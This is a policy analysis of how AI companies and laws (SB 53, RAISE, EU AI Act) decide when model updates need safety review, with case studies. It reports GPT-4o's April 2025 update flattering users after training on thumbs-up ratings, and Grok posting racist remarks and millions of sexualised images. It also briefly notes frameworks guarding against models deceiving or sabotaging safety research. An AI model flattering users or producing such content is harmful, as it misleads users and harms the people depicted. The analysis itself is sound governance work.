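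Some risks can't trigger a review under this framework, however much an update increases them. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argued that the point of such a framework is to track risks long before they become problems. An update that made ChatGPT much more manipulative, but no better at biology or hacking, would not clearly fall under section 3.2.

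### Astra and the missing update

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before any model reached it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. On 18 August it told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, but it was still using the April 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by early December.

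For Critical models, the old text required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI introduced stricter security controls and paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet them, while other work continued. This may count as the promised halt, depending on whether the hastily written controls qualify as the "specified" safeguards the framework required. It was at least a serious response. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold.

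The Astra episode shows a trigger working before any release. Test results on an unfinished model set it off, whereas the framework covers models in development only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that they could pose a severe risk at that stage. The company has since added a more concrete trigger. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model "of Sol capability or higher". Someone still has to judge whether a new model matches Sol, but Sol is a fixed version that staff can test against, while the word "frontier" gives them no fixed point of comparison.

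### Material changes and six-month checks

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework deals with models already in use. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to reassessing a model and updating the model's report when there are reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting its risks no longer holds. The framework's examples are further post-training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. The last two can happen without any change to the model.

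OpenAI will also decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It measures change since the report's last update, which guards against cumulative drift, as Anthropic's old rule did. What counts as "material" is still open, so after eight updates of 1.2 times each, OpenAI would compare the model with the right version but could still conclude that the total change was immaterial.

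OpenAI makes three exceptions. It will not consider a report update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice. The second exception saves work on a report that will soon be out of date, but customers may keep using the old model for a year, and a report on its successor won't cover how the old model had changed. The framework also sets no date for checking again whether an update is needed if the planned release is delayed.

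Separately, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risks have changed. This nearly solves the circular problem in the Preparedness Framework, but the word "may" leaves the tests optional. If a light automated test were compulsory for every update, it would find the unexpected jumps, and only those updates would need the more demanding assessment. The trigger would then no longer depend on an engineer's guess about whether the update mattered.

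### Anthropic's "significantly more capable"

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than with each release. Each report covers all its publicly released models and some that it uses only internally. Between reports, a public release triggers a separate analysis if Anthropic determines that the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed.

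Comparing a new model with *every* earlier model solves the drift problem, because unreviewed updates never become the reference. But it also means a model can change a great deal without triggering a new analysis, as long as a stronger one has already been analysed. Suppose Tern Mini becomes ten times better at planning a chemical attack and ends up just below full-sized Tern, which has already been analysed. Under Anthropic-style rules, Tern Mini needs no new analysis, even if it is free and Tern is available only to vetted companies.

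Changes in safeguards raise the same difficulty. If Anthropic removed the filters from Claude Fable 5 for everyone, the model would be no more capable, so the wording on capability would not require a separate analysis. Anthropic does commit to keeping its practices in line with its latest Risk Report or reporting noteworthy deviations, generally in the next report, which could be months away. OpenAI's wording on changed deployment conditions is better on this point because it would trigger a review before the filters were removed.

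For models used only inside the company, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed. A slow determination therefore postpones the deadline. A firmer rule requires the regular Risk Reports to include any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, although "large-scale" is open to interpretation.

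The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, and the officer also makes the judgment calls about what the policy means. It is good that Anthropic has an identifiable person to classify releases and updates, but that person is not independent of the company. In November 2026 the company added a trigger that leaves much less room for interpretation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that as an experiment Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The length of the wait is clear, though people at the company may still disagree about which models are new.

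### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025, a day before it published its new Preparedness Framework. The release had no system card, the document in which companies usually describe a model's safety tests. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there would be no separate card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

GPT-4.1 was a significant update. OpenAI reported that it solved 55% of the problems on a standard test of fixing software bugs, compared with 33% for GPT-4o, the model it was meant to improve on. Soon after the release, the researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers substantially more often than GPT-4o when both were fine-tuned on insecure code. This doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was dangerous as sold, but a comparison with GPT-4o would reveal this kind of difference, while a comparison of overall capability would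 miss it.

When GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT in May, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and did not surpass o3 in intelligence, so the safety considerations were substantial but different from those for frontier models. OpenAI also put some of GPT-4.1's safety scores on a new public page.

This is a decent argument about catastrophic risk. If o3 can do everything dangerous that GPT-4.1 can, and OpenAI has tested o3, a full assessment of GPT-4.1 may add little. But GPT-4.1 first went on sale in April, two days before o3, so customers could not have made the comparison then. In the framework, OpenAI promises public results only for "major deployments", so it broke no rule by leaving out the card. The dispute was about publication. Without the card, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had skipped any tests.

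### "Experimental"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and described it as its most intelligent model, so nobody could say the model was behind the frontier. Google instead called the release "experimental". Within days it opened the model to people with free accounts, but it didn't publish a model card (its equivalent of a system card) until about three weeks after launch.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on the Gemini models, told TechCrunch that experimental releases are limited releases meant to gather feedback, and that Google would publish the model card when the model became generally available. She said the company had already tested the model for safety and had people attack it to look for weaknesses. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the transparency commitments it made at an international summit in Seoul in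 2024. Google said it was honouring them.

Limited trials are useful because they reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, but Google's trial of Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't very limited. The label "experimental" described how finished Google thought the product was, while the risk to the public depended on who could use it and for what. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India raised the same issue on a smaller scale. A trigger based on the number of users, such as access by more than 1,000 people outside the company, would have treated the Gemini model as released in March, whatever Google called it. The trigger that Google DeepMind adopted that September, the first external deployment, should also cover experimental releases, unless the company decides that experiments don't count as deployments.

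## Small updates that caused large problems: ChatGPT and Grok

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were new models, but updates to existing products have also caused problems. Ten days after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model already in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. That spring and summer, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice had to explain why a change to the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, had led the chatbot to post racist material. A compute threshold would not have triggered a review of any of these changes, because the GPT-4o update mostly changed the model's personality and editing a chatbot's instructions uses no training compute.

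### The flattering ChatGPT

In the year after it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI released five major updates that focused on the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes these updates. Engineers test many small adjustments separately, combine them in one model and evaluate the result. Much of the training is reinforcement learning, in which several "reward signals" score the model's answers.

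For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings probably increased the flattery further because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

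OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its offline evaluations, which use stored questions rather than live users, generally looked good. In an A/B test, where a company gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, the trial users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time and the company's published guide to model behaviour discourages it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because the trial users were pleased, and later called this "the wrong call".

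The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn good ratings. If the model had learned to do that by flattering people, this flaw would help it pass the test. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were the only evidence that didn't depend on pleasing the user.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the faulty model for three or four days, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company did not estimate how many users it had harmed.

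A better trigger for review would not have prevented this, because the update was reviewed. The problem was that the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for faults such as deception more to track progress than to block launches. It has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results are good. It also said it would add tests for flattery, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle".

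OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Taken literally, that would send every launch to review, but with it OpenAI promised only to try to tell users about subtle changes. The episode does show that reviewers need to see the combined model, because a company that assessed each adjustment separately could have judged none of them material and still shipped this update.

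### Edits to Grok's instructions

Grok answers questions in its own app and in public, through an account on Musk's social network, X. In February 2025, users who read its system prompt, which xAI had left publicly visible, found a new instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI removed the instruction as soon as people pointed it out. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said that Musk had not been involved and that "the system is working as it should".

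At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt for Grok's account on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that, for a few hours, Grok answered questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk has often repeated. xAI blamed an employee's "unauthorized modification", which had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company took nearly two days to give this explanation, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025).

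xAI already had a review process that should have covered this edit, and it admitted that someone had "circumvented" it. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to make it impossible for staff to edit a prompt without review, and to set up round-the-clock monitoring. The second promise was the important one. No definition of a material change would have stopped an employee who was ignoring the process anyway, but software that rejects unapproved edits might have.

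In early July xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025), as long as the claims were substantiated (Fortune, 2025). On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line the same day (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025).

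When xAI apologised that Friday, however, it blamed a different change. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a code update restored old, discarded instructions. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. If the earlier posts in a thread were hateful, Grok's replies were too. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI first saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, so at least three hours passed before it shut off the account's replies.

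This explanation is plausible, but only xAI could check it. Its engineers found the lines responsible through "ablations", removing parts of the instructions and seeing how the answers changed. Outsiders couldn't repeat those experiments. They also can't tell how much the published line contributed, because xAI removed it on the same day it stopped the replies.

If the explanation is right, a rule covering "any edit to the system prompt" might not have covered the July change, because the engineers were editing code. A safer rule would cover any change to the text the model receives, whatever the cause. Reviewers would also need to test that text as well as read it. An instruction to match the tone of a post looks harmless, and Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". xAI could have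 run its experiments just as easily before the update, with some hateful threads among the test posts. Testing only single questions would probably not have revealed the fault, which depended on what other people had already written.

### Grok's image editor

In December 2025 xAI built image-editing tools into X. Anyone could ask Grok's account to alter a photograph of a real person, and Grok would post the result publicly. Use surged on 31 December after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis. It conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

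The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a wider definition that included men and children. It examined a random sample of 20,000 images from 11 days, judged 65% of them to be sexualised, and estimated a total of about three million. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which gave an estimate of 23,000. With so few in the sample, chance alone could move that figure by about a fifth in either direction. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group also didn't separate edited photographs of real people from invented ones. For these reasons 23,000 shouldn't be quoted as a minimum, but the problem would still be large after any plausible correction.

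xAI and X had more warning here than OpenAI had about flattery. Grok's earlier image features had produced nonconsensual sexual images in August 2024, according to Lawfare. X's safety teams repeatedly told managers that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, and for most of 2025 xAI's own safety team had two or three people. Those details come from insiders who spoke to the Washington Post, whose investigation heise online's *Media report* summarises. A former engineer, Devin Kim, has since sued xAI, alleging that it fired him in September 2025 shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, as Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports. His claims are untested.

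Outsiders could measure the problem almost at once. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January for *Grok Unleashed*, and found that 53% contained people in minimal clothing. On 8 January, X limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January, it said it had blocked everyone on X from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private.

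Several countries banned Grok, and regulators in others opened investigations. Two of the investigations matter here because they rest on laws that already imposed duties when a company changed its product. In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires a platform to update its risk assessment before making "any significant changes" to its service. The regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January and a week later began to investigate whether X had met this and other duties. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary of Ofcom's guidance, routine tweaks don't require a new assessment, but features such as live streaming or direct messaging do. A public tool for altering strangers' photographs seems to require one too.

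The European Union's Digital Services Act has a similar trigger. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission announced an inquiry into whether X had sent it a risk assessment before deploying Grok features with a "critical impact" on the platform's risks. According to the legal scholar Vergnolle in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), X had published three annual risk reports under the act, and none of them assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or closely related to it.

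Neither regulator has decided whether X broke the law it enforces. In October, Ofcom narrowed its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) to illegal content and set aside the duties specific to children, without making findings on them. The Commission's inquiry was still open in early December. But both laws let the platform decide first whether its own change is significant or critical, and the regulators began asking only after the images had spread. If X did misjudge the feature, any penalty will come at least a year too late to protect the people in the photographs.

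### Which triggers would have fired

The table compares four kinds of trigger. "Capability" means the dangerous skills that the companies' policies track, such as hacking. "Behaviour" means a pre-launch test of what the changed product does.

| Change | Layer | Capability | Behaviour | Reach | User complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Post-training | No | Only with a test for flattery, or if testers' doubts counted | Yes | By the third day |
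| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | No | Yes, on almost any ordinary questions | Yes | Within hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that supplied old instructions | No | Yes, if the tests included hateful threads | Yes | By the next morning |
| Grok image editor, December 2025 | Tools and access | No | Yes, on simple attempts at misuse | Yes | Within days |

The capability trigger fails in each of these cases, and a lower threshold wouldn't help. Software for undressing people in photographs existed before Grok's image editor, but Grok made this easy and offered it inside a large social network. According to Conger and colleagues, one of the biggest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok was posting more than ten times that many images a day, though by no means all of its images were sexual.

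A rule based on reach would flag all of these updates, but it would also flag a new font in ChatGPT. Reach is more useful for deciding how thoroughly to test a change than whether the change is dangerous. A company could also watch for sudden growth. Grok averaged about 35,000 images a day before the surge and 490,000 a day during it, so a rule that paused any image feature whose use had tripled would have sent this one to review well before X restricted it. Such a rule would also flag harmless crazes, such as turning pets into cartoons, but a reviewer could clear those quickly by looking at a few hundred images.

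Complaints are good evidence that a company should withdraw something, but they arrive after the harm has started. They also reveal some faults better than others. People object quickly when a chatbot praises Hitler or edits photos to undress them, but someone whose bad idea it calls brilliant may give the response a thumbs-up.

Behaviour is the best of the four, but testing it catches only the problems somebody has thought to test for. OpenAI's testers noticed something that no test measured. A sensible trigger would therefore send an update to review when an experienced tester has doubts, even if the update has failed no test.

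### The case against reviewing every change

Prompts and filters change constantly, and many of the changes are repairs. OpenAI's Sunday-night edit to the system prompt protected users while the company prepared the slower rollback. A week after the "MechaHitler" posts, xAI found that its new model, Grok 4, searched the web when asked for its surname and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". xAI fixed this by changing the prompt, and it published the edit (Willison, 2025). Suppose Tern's makers repair ten serious faults a year this way and approval takes two days. Users would then spend up to 20 extra days a year with faults that the company already knew how to fix.

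Review can also fail, as it did with GPT-4o, and OpenAI argues that real use reveals subtle problems that tests miss. On this view, a company should release small changes quickly, monitor them closely and reverse its mistakes. In defending the February edit, Babuschkin argued that outsiders will do some of this monitoring for free if they can read the prompt.

This is a strong argument against sending every edit to a committee, but a much weaker one against testing every edit. A company can automatically run a fixed set of questions through a chatbot before an edit goes live, and involve people only if the answers change in a worrying way. After the May incident, xAI promised that no employee would be able to change a prompt without review, so even a company that likes to move fast thought reviewing every prompt change was workable.

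Urgent repairs need a quicker route. Restoring a version that reviewers have already examined shouldn't need fresh approval, and neither should switching a feature off. Other emergency fixes could go live at once and be reviewed within a day or two. But the company shouldn't be able to use this route just by calling an update a fix. Musk had promised an update that would "significantly" improve Grok's answers a few days before Grok praised Hitler. Reviewers should also check restrictions after they take effect, since X's first response to the image scandal cut the number of images but left the editor open to anyone who paid.

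Publishing prompts helps, but it's a poor substitute for any of this. Readers caught the February edit because it was in the text they could see. They had much less chance of catching the old instructions that xAI's code brought back in July. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes another gap. In tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI had removed the February instruction and said it hadn't changed the prompt since. The company may have been using further training or some other control that the public couldn't see. Babuschkin called a request for more openness about such controls a "good point."

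## How California and the European Union treat modified models

The British and European platform laws that X may have broken cover websites and apps. California, New York and the European Union also have laws about AI models themselves, which must apply to models that keep changing after release. California's law, SB 53, requires a company to publish a report on a new or "substantially modified" model, and leaves large companies to work out what that phrase means. When a company retrains its own model, EU law treats the result as the same model, however much it has changed. The EU's numerical test for modifications applies only to those made by somebody else.

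### California's "substantially modified" versions

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers only models trained with a very large amount of computation. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶" operations. This total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer.

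A model can therefore become a frontier model through updates alone. Suppose Tern's main training took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and each later round of reinforcement learning takes another 6 × 10²⁴. After one round the total is 9.6 × 10²⁵, still below the threshold. The second round brings it to 1.02 × 10²⁶, and Tern is covered. The total never resets, so small updates can't keep a model below the threshold indefinitely.

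Once a model is over the threshold, whether a modified version needs a report is a matter of judgment. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the report must also summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information is enough.

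SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to publish a safety framework explaining, among other things, how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". California could have borrowed the definition in an earlier state law on disclosing training data, which counts any update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including by retraining or fine-tuning, as a substantial modification.

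Letting developers define "substantial modification" has some advantages. They know their products better than legislators do, and can revise a definition faster than a legislature can amend a law. The definitions are also binding on large developers, who break the law if they don't comply with their own frameworks. If Tern's makers wrote that any fine-tuning on virology data counts as a substantial modification, California could hold them to it.

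But the law sets no minimum standard for the definition. Tern's makers could equally write that a version is substantially modified when senior staff consider it so, and that would arguably count as explaining how they decide. A developer with less revenue needs no framework, so nobody has to define the phrase for its models. It must still publish the basic report, but the law's civil penalties don't apply to it.

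For large developers, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and much less for the companies that build the best-known models. Whistleblower protection may matter more, because employees who work on the most serious safety risks are much more likely than outsiders to know that a company changed its model. The law bars developers from punishing these employees for telling the attorney general about a suspected violation, which could include a missed report on a modified model.

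How the law applies also depends on what counts as "deploying" a model. Giving a model to outsiders doesn't count if the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate it. This sensibly allows a company to send a model to safety testers before it writes up their results. Google called its public launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro an experiment, and a company could try to use the exception by doing the same. That ought to fail, since most members of the public would be using the model rather than evaluating it.

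Using a model only inside the company doesn't count as deployment either, so it requires no public report. But a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

Under California's SB 53, the argument over whether GPT-4.1 was a "frontier model" would have been about whether its training compute exceeded a set threshold. Outsiders would still struggle to check this, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to include a model's training compute in the transparency report. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether people other than the developer can verify them.

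The law would have done little about flattery in GPT-4o or the edits to Grok's instructions. The risk summaries cover only catastrophes, defined as single incidents of certain kinds that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Editing a system prompt also probably doesn't count as modifying the model.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within weeks, a complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex showed what can happen when a company's own wording becomes legally enforceable. OpenAI released the programming model on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), it combined the coding performance of one recent model with the reasoning of another. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI published a system card, so the dispute wasn't about whether the model needed a report.

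The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

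OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the system card, where it had said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods.

The Midas Project interprets a High rating as enough to require the safeguards. Under OpenAI's interpretation, somebody must also judge how autonomous the model is, and people could easily disagree about that. The same system card says GPT-5.3-Codex can "take on long-running tasks". This may not be what OpenAI means by long-range autonomy, but a reader could reasonably think it is.

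The timing is also awkward, because OpenAI explained what its rule meant in the system card for the model whose release depended on that meaning. OpenAI may have been honestly clarifying what it had always intended. But if it had made a material change to the framework itself, SB 53 would have required it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't obviously require either for a clarification in a system card.

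SB 53 may reward companies for writing vague frameworks, because a company can usually read vague wording in a way that makes it compliant, whereas breaches of a precise framework are easy to spot. The law also bans misleading statements about compliance but makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and ambiguous wording makes that exception easier to use.

The Midas Project couldn't sue OpenAI under SB 53 because only the attorney general can. The attorney general does not appear to have announced any action over the complaint, or any penalty under the law. This doesn't show that OpenAI's reading of the law was right, since no court or official seems to have ruled on it, but a company may still treat the lack of enforcement as permission.

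### New York follows California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to change it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, describes the amended act as close to California's law in many respects.

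New York treats modified models as California does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) sets out the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the same report for a new or "substantially modified" model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that, as in California, a developer's framework has to cover how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a report. Companies will presumably use one definition of "substantially modified" for both states, so if it is weak in California, it will be weak in New York too.

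California and New York do little to regulate companies that modify another developer's model. In New York, businesses that only use, host or build products on another developer's model are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. California's SB 53 covers developers that have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to cross its threshold. A company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little computing power therefore seems to fall outside SB 53, even if it makes the model far more dangerous.

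Hochul's agreement with lawmakers addressed what happens after a modified model causes harm. Her memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), described a duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. California usually allows 15 days from discovery. If someone unconnected with the developer had modified the model, the developer's report could explain the limits of what it knew. That is fair to a company that has published its weights and doesn't know how someone else changed them, but it doesn't require anyone to examine those changes beforehand.

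### One model, however often it changes

The EU's AI Act applies its most demanding safety duties only to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. The act presumes that a model is this capable if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how it applies these rules. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

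A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their use of chips well in advance, so the notice can fall due before main training begins. The company may argue that its model is an exception, but it must provide the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. If it exempts one for other reasons, the company must notify it again when the facts change substantially. The threshold may also change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to review it that year.

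Under the guidelines, a model's "lifecycle" begins with the large pre-training run, and everything the company does to the model afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same model. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the original company's later changes therefore never create a new model.

This approach removes one way to game the law, because the duties of Tern's makers continue whether they call an update "Tern 2" or still call it Tern. They must assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, and do more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. The drawback is that no event, such as the arrival of a new version, automatically triggers a full assessment, so somebody at the company has to notice when the last one no longer fits.

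The guidelines also don't make clear whether Tern Mini, the cheaper model trained on Tern's outputs, is a later stage of Tern's lifecycle or a separate model with its own compute total. The Commission mentions distillation as one reason it is hard to say where a model begins and ends.

Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they first sold in the EU before 2 August 2025 into line with the act, and the Commission applies this deadline throughout a model's lifecycle. A model that went on sale in July 2025 therefore seems to keep the 2027 deadline even if the company retrains it in the meantime, while a new model that went on sale a month later had to comply from the start. Until the deadline passes, companies have a reason to build on an old pre-training run and call the result an update.

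### The one-third rule

The Commission treats modifications by other companies differently. Suppose a hospital software company retrains Tern on medical records. The company becomes the legal "provider" of the modified model, with a provider's duties, only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

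If Tern's training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. A modification that takes 5 × 10²⁴ operations uses a sixth of the original training compute and is below the threshold, so the hospital firm does not become a provider.

Now suppose the firm doesn't know how much compute went into Tern and can't estimate it. Tern is a model with systemic risk, so the Commission replaces the unknown figure with the 10²⁵ threshold and takes a third of that, about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The same modification now uses one and a half times that amount, so the firm becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission. Its paperwork on training data and documentation need cover only the modification, but it must also assess and reduce systemic risk.

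The retrained model is equally dangerous in both cases, and the only difference is that the firm knows less in the second. The substitute line is stricter whenever the original model used more than 10²⁵ operations, which is true of every model that the presumption catches, so firms have a good reason to ask for the original model's figure or estimate it. The guidelines allow a margin of error of 30%, so an estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ would put the line somewhere between 7 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵. The hospital firm would be below the line anywhere in that range. But Tern's makers also gain some power over their customers, because disclosing or withholding the figure can determine which side of the line a firm is on.

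The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed amount because retraining a large model on a given set of data takes more compute than retraining a small one. A fixed threshold would be stricter for large models for no good reason. One third is still a very high fraction. On Davidson and colleagues' figures, fine-tuning Tern would typically take less than 3 × 10²³ operations, which is less than a thirtieth of the threshold.

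The European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet its compute criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* adds that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. This spares thousands of small firms from duties they could hardly perform, which is a reasonable aim, but the rule is a poor test of whether a modification has made a model more dangerous. Compute is supposed to be only an indicator of significant change, so the Commission could in principle pursue a small but dangerous modification, though a firm that read the FAQ would have little reason to expect this.

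Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) reads the guidelines as leaving the original provider responsible for another firm's modifications below the threshold, unless that firm sells the model under its own name or trademark. Tern's makers could accept that responsibility if customers fine-tuned Tern on the makers' own computers, where the makers could inspect the data and test the result, but they could do neither for customers who had downloaded the weights.

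### When a model report needs updating

The EU's Code of Practice contains the details on a company's updates to its own models. The code is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show that they comply with the act. A company that signs it writes a "model report" explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

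Under the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds. Examples include:

- a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computation while it answers;
- a material change in how people use the model or in the products built on it;
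- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one;
- evidence that the original tests were misleading, or much better methods of testing;
- any condition that the company itself listed in the report as one that would undermine its case.

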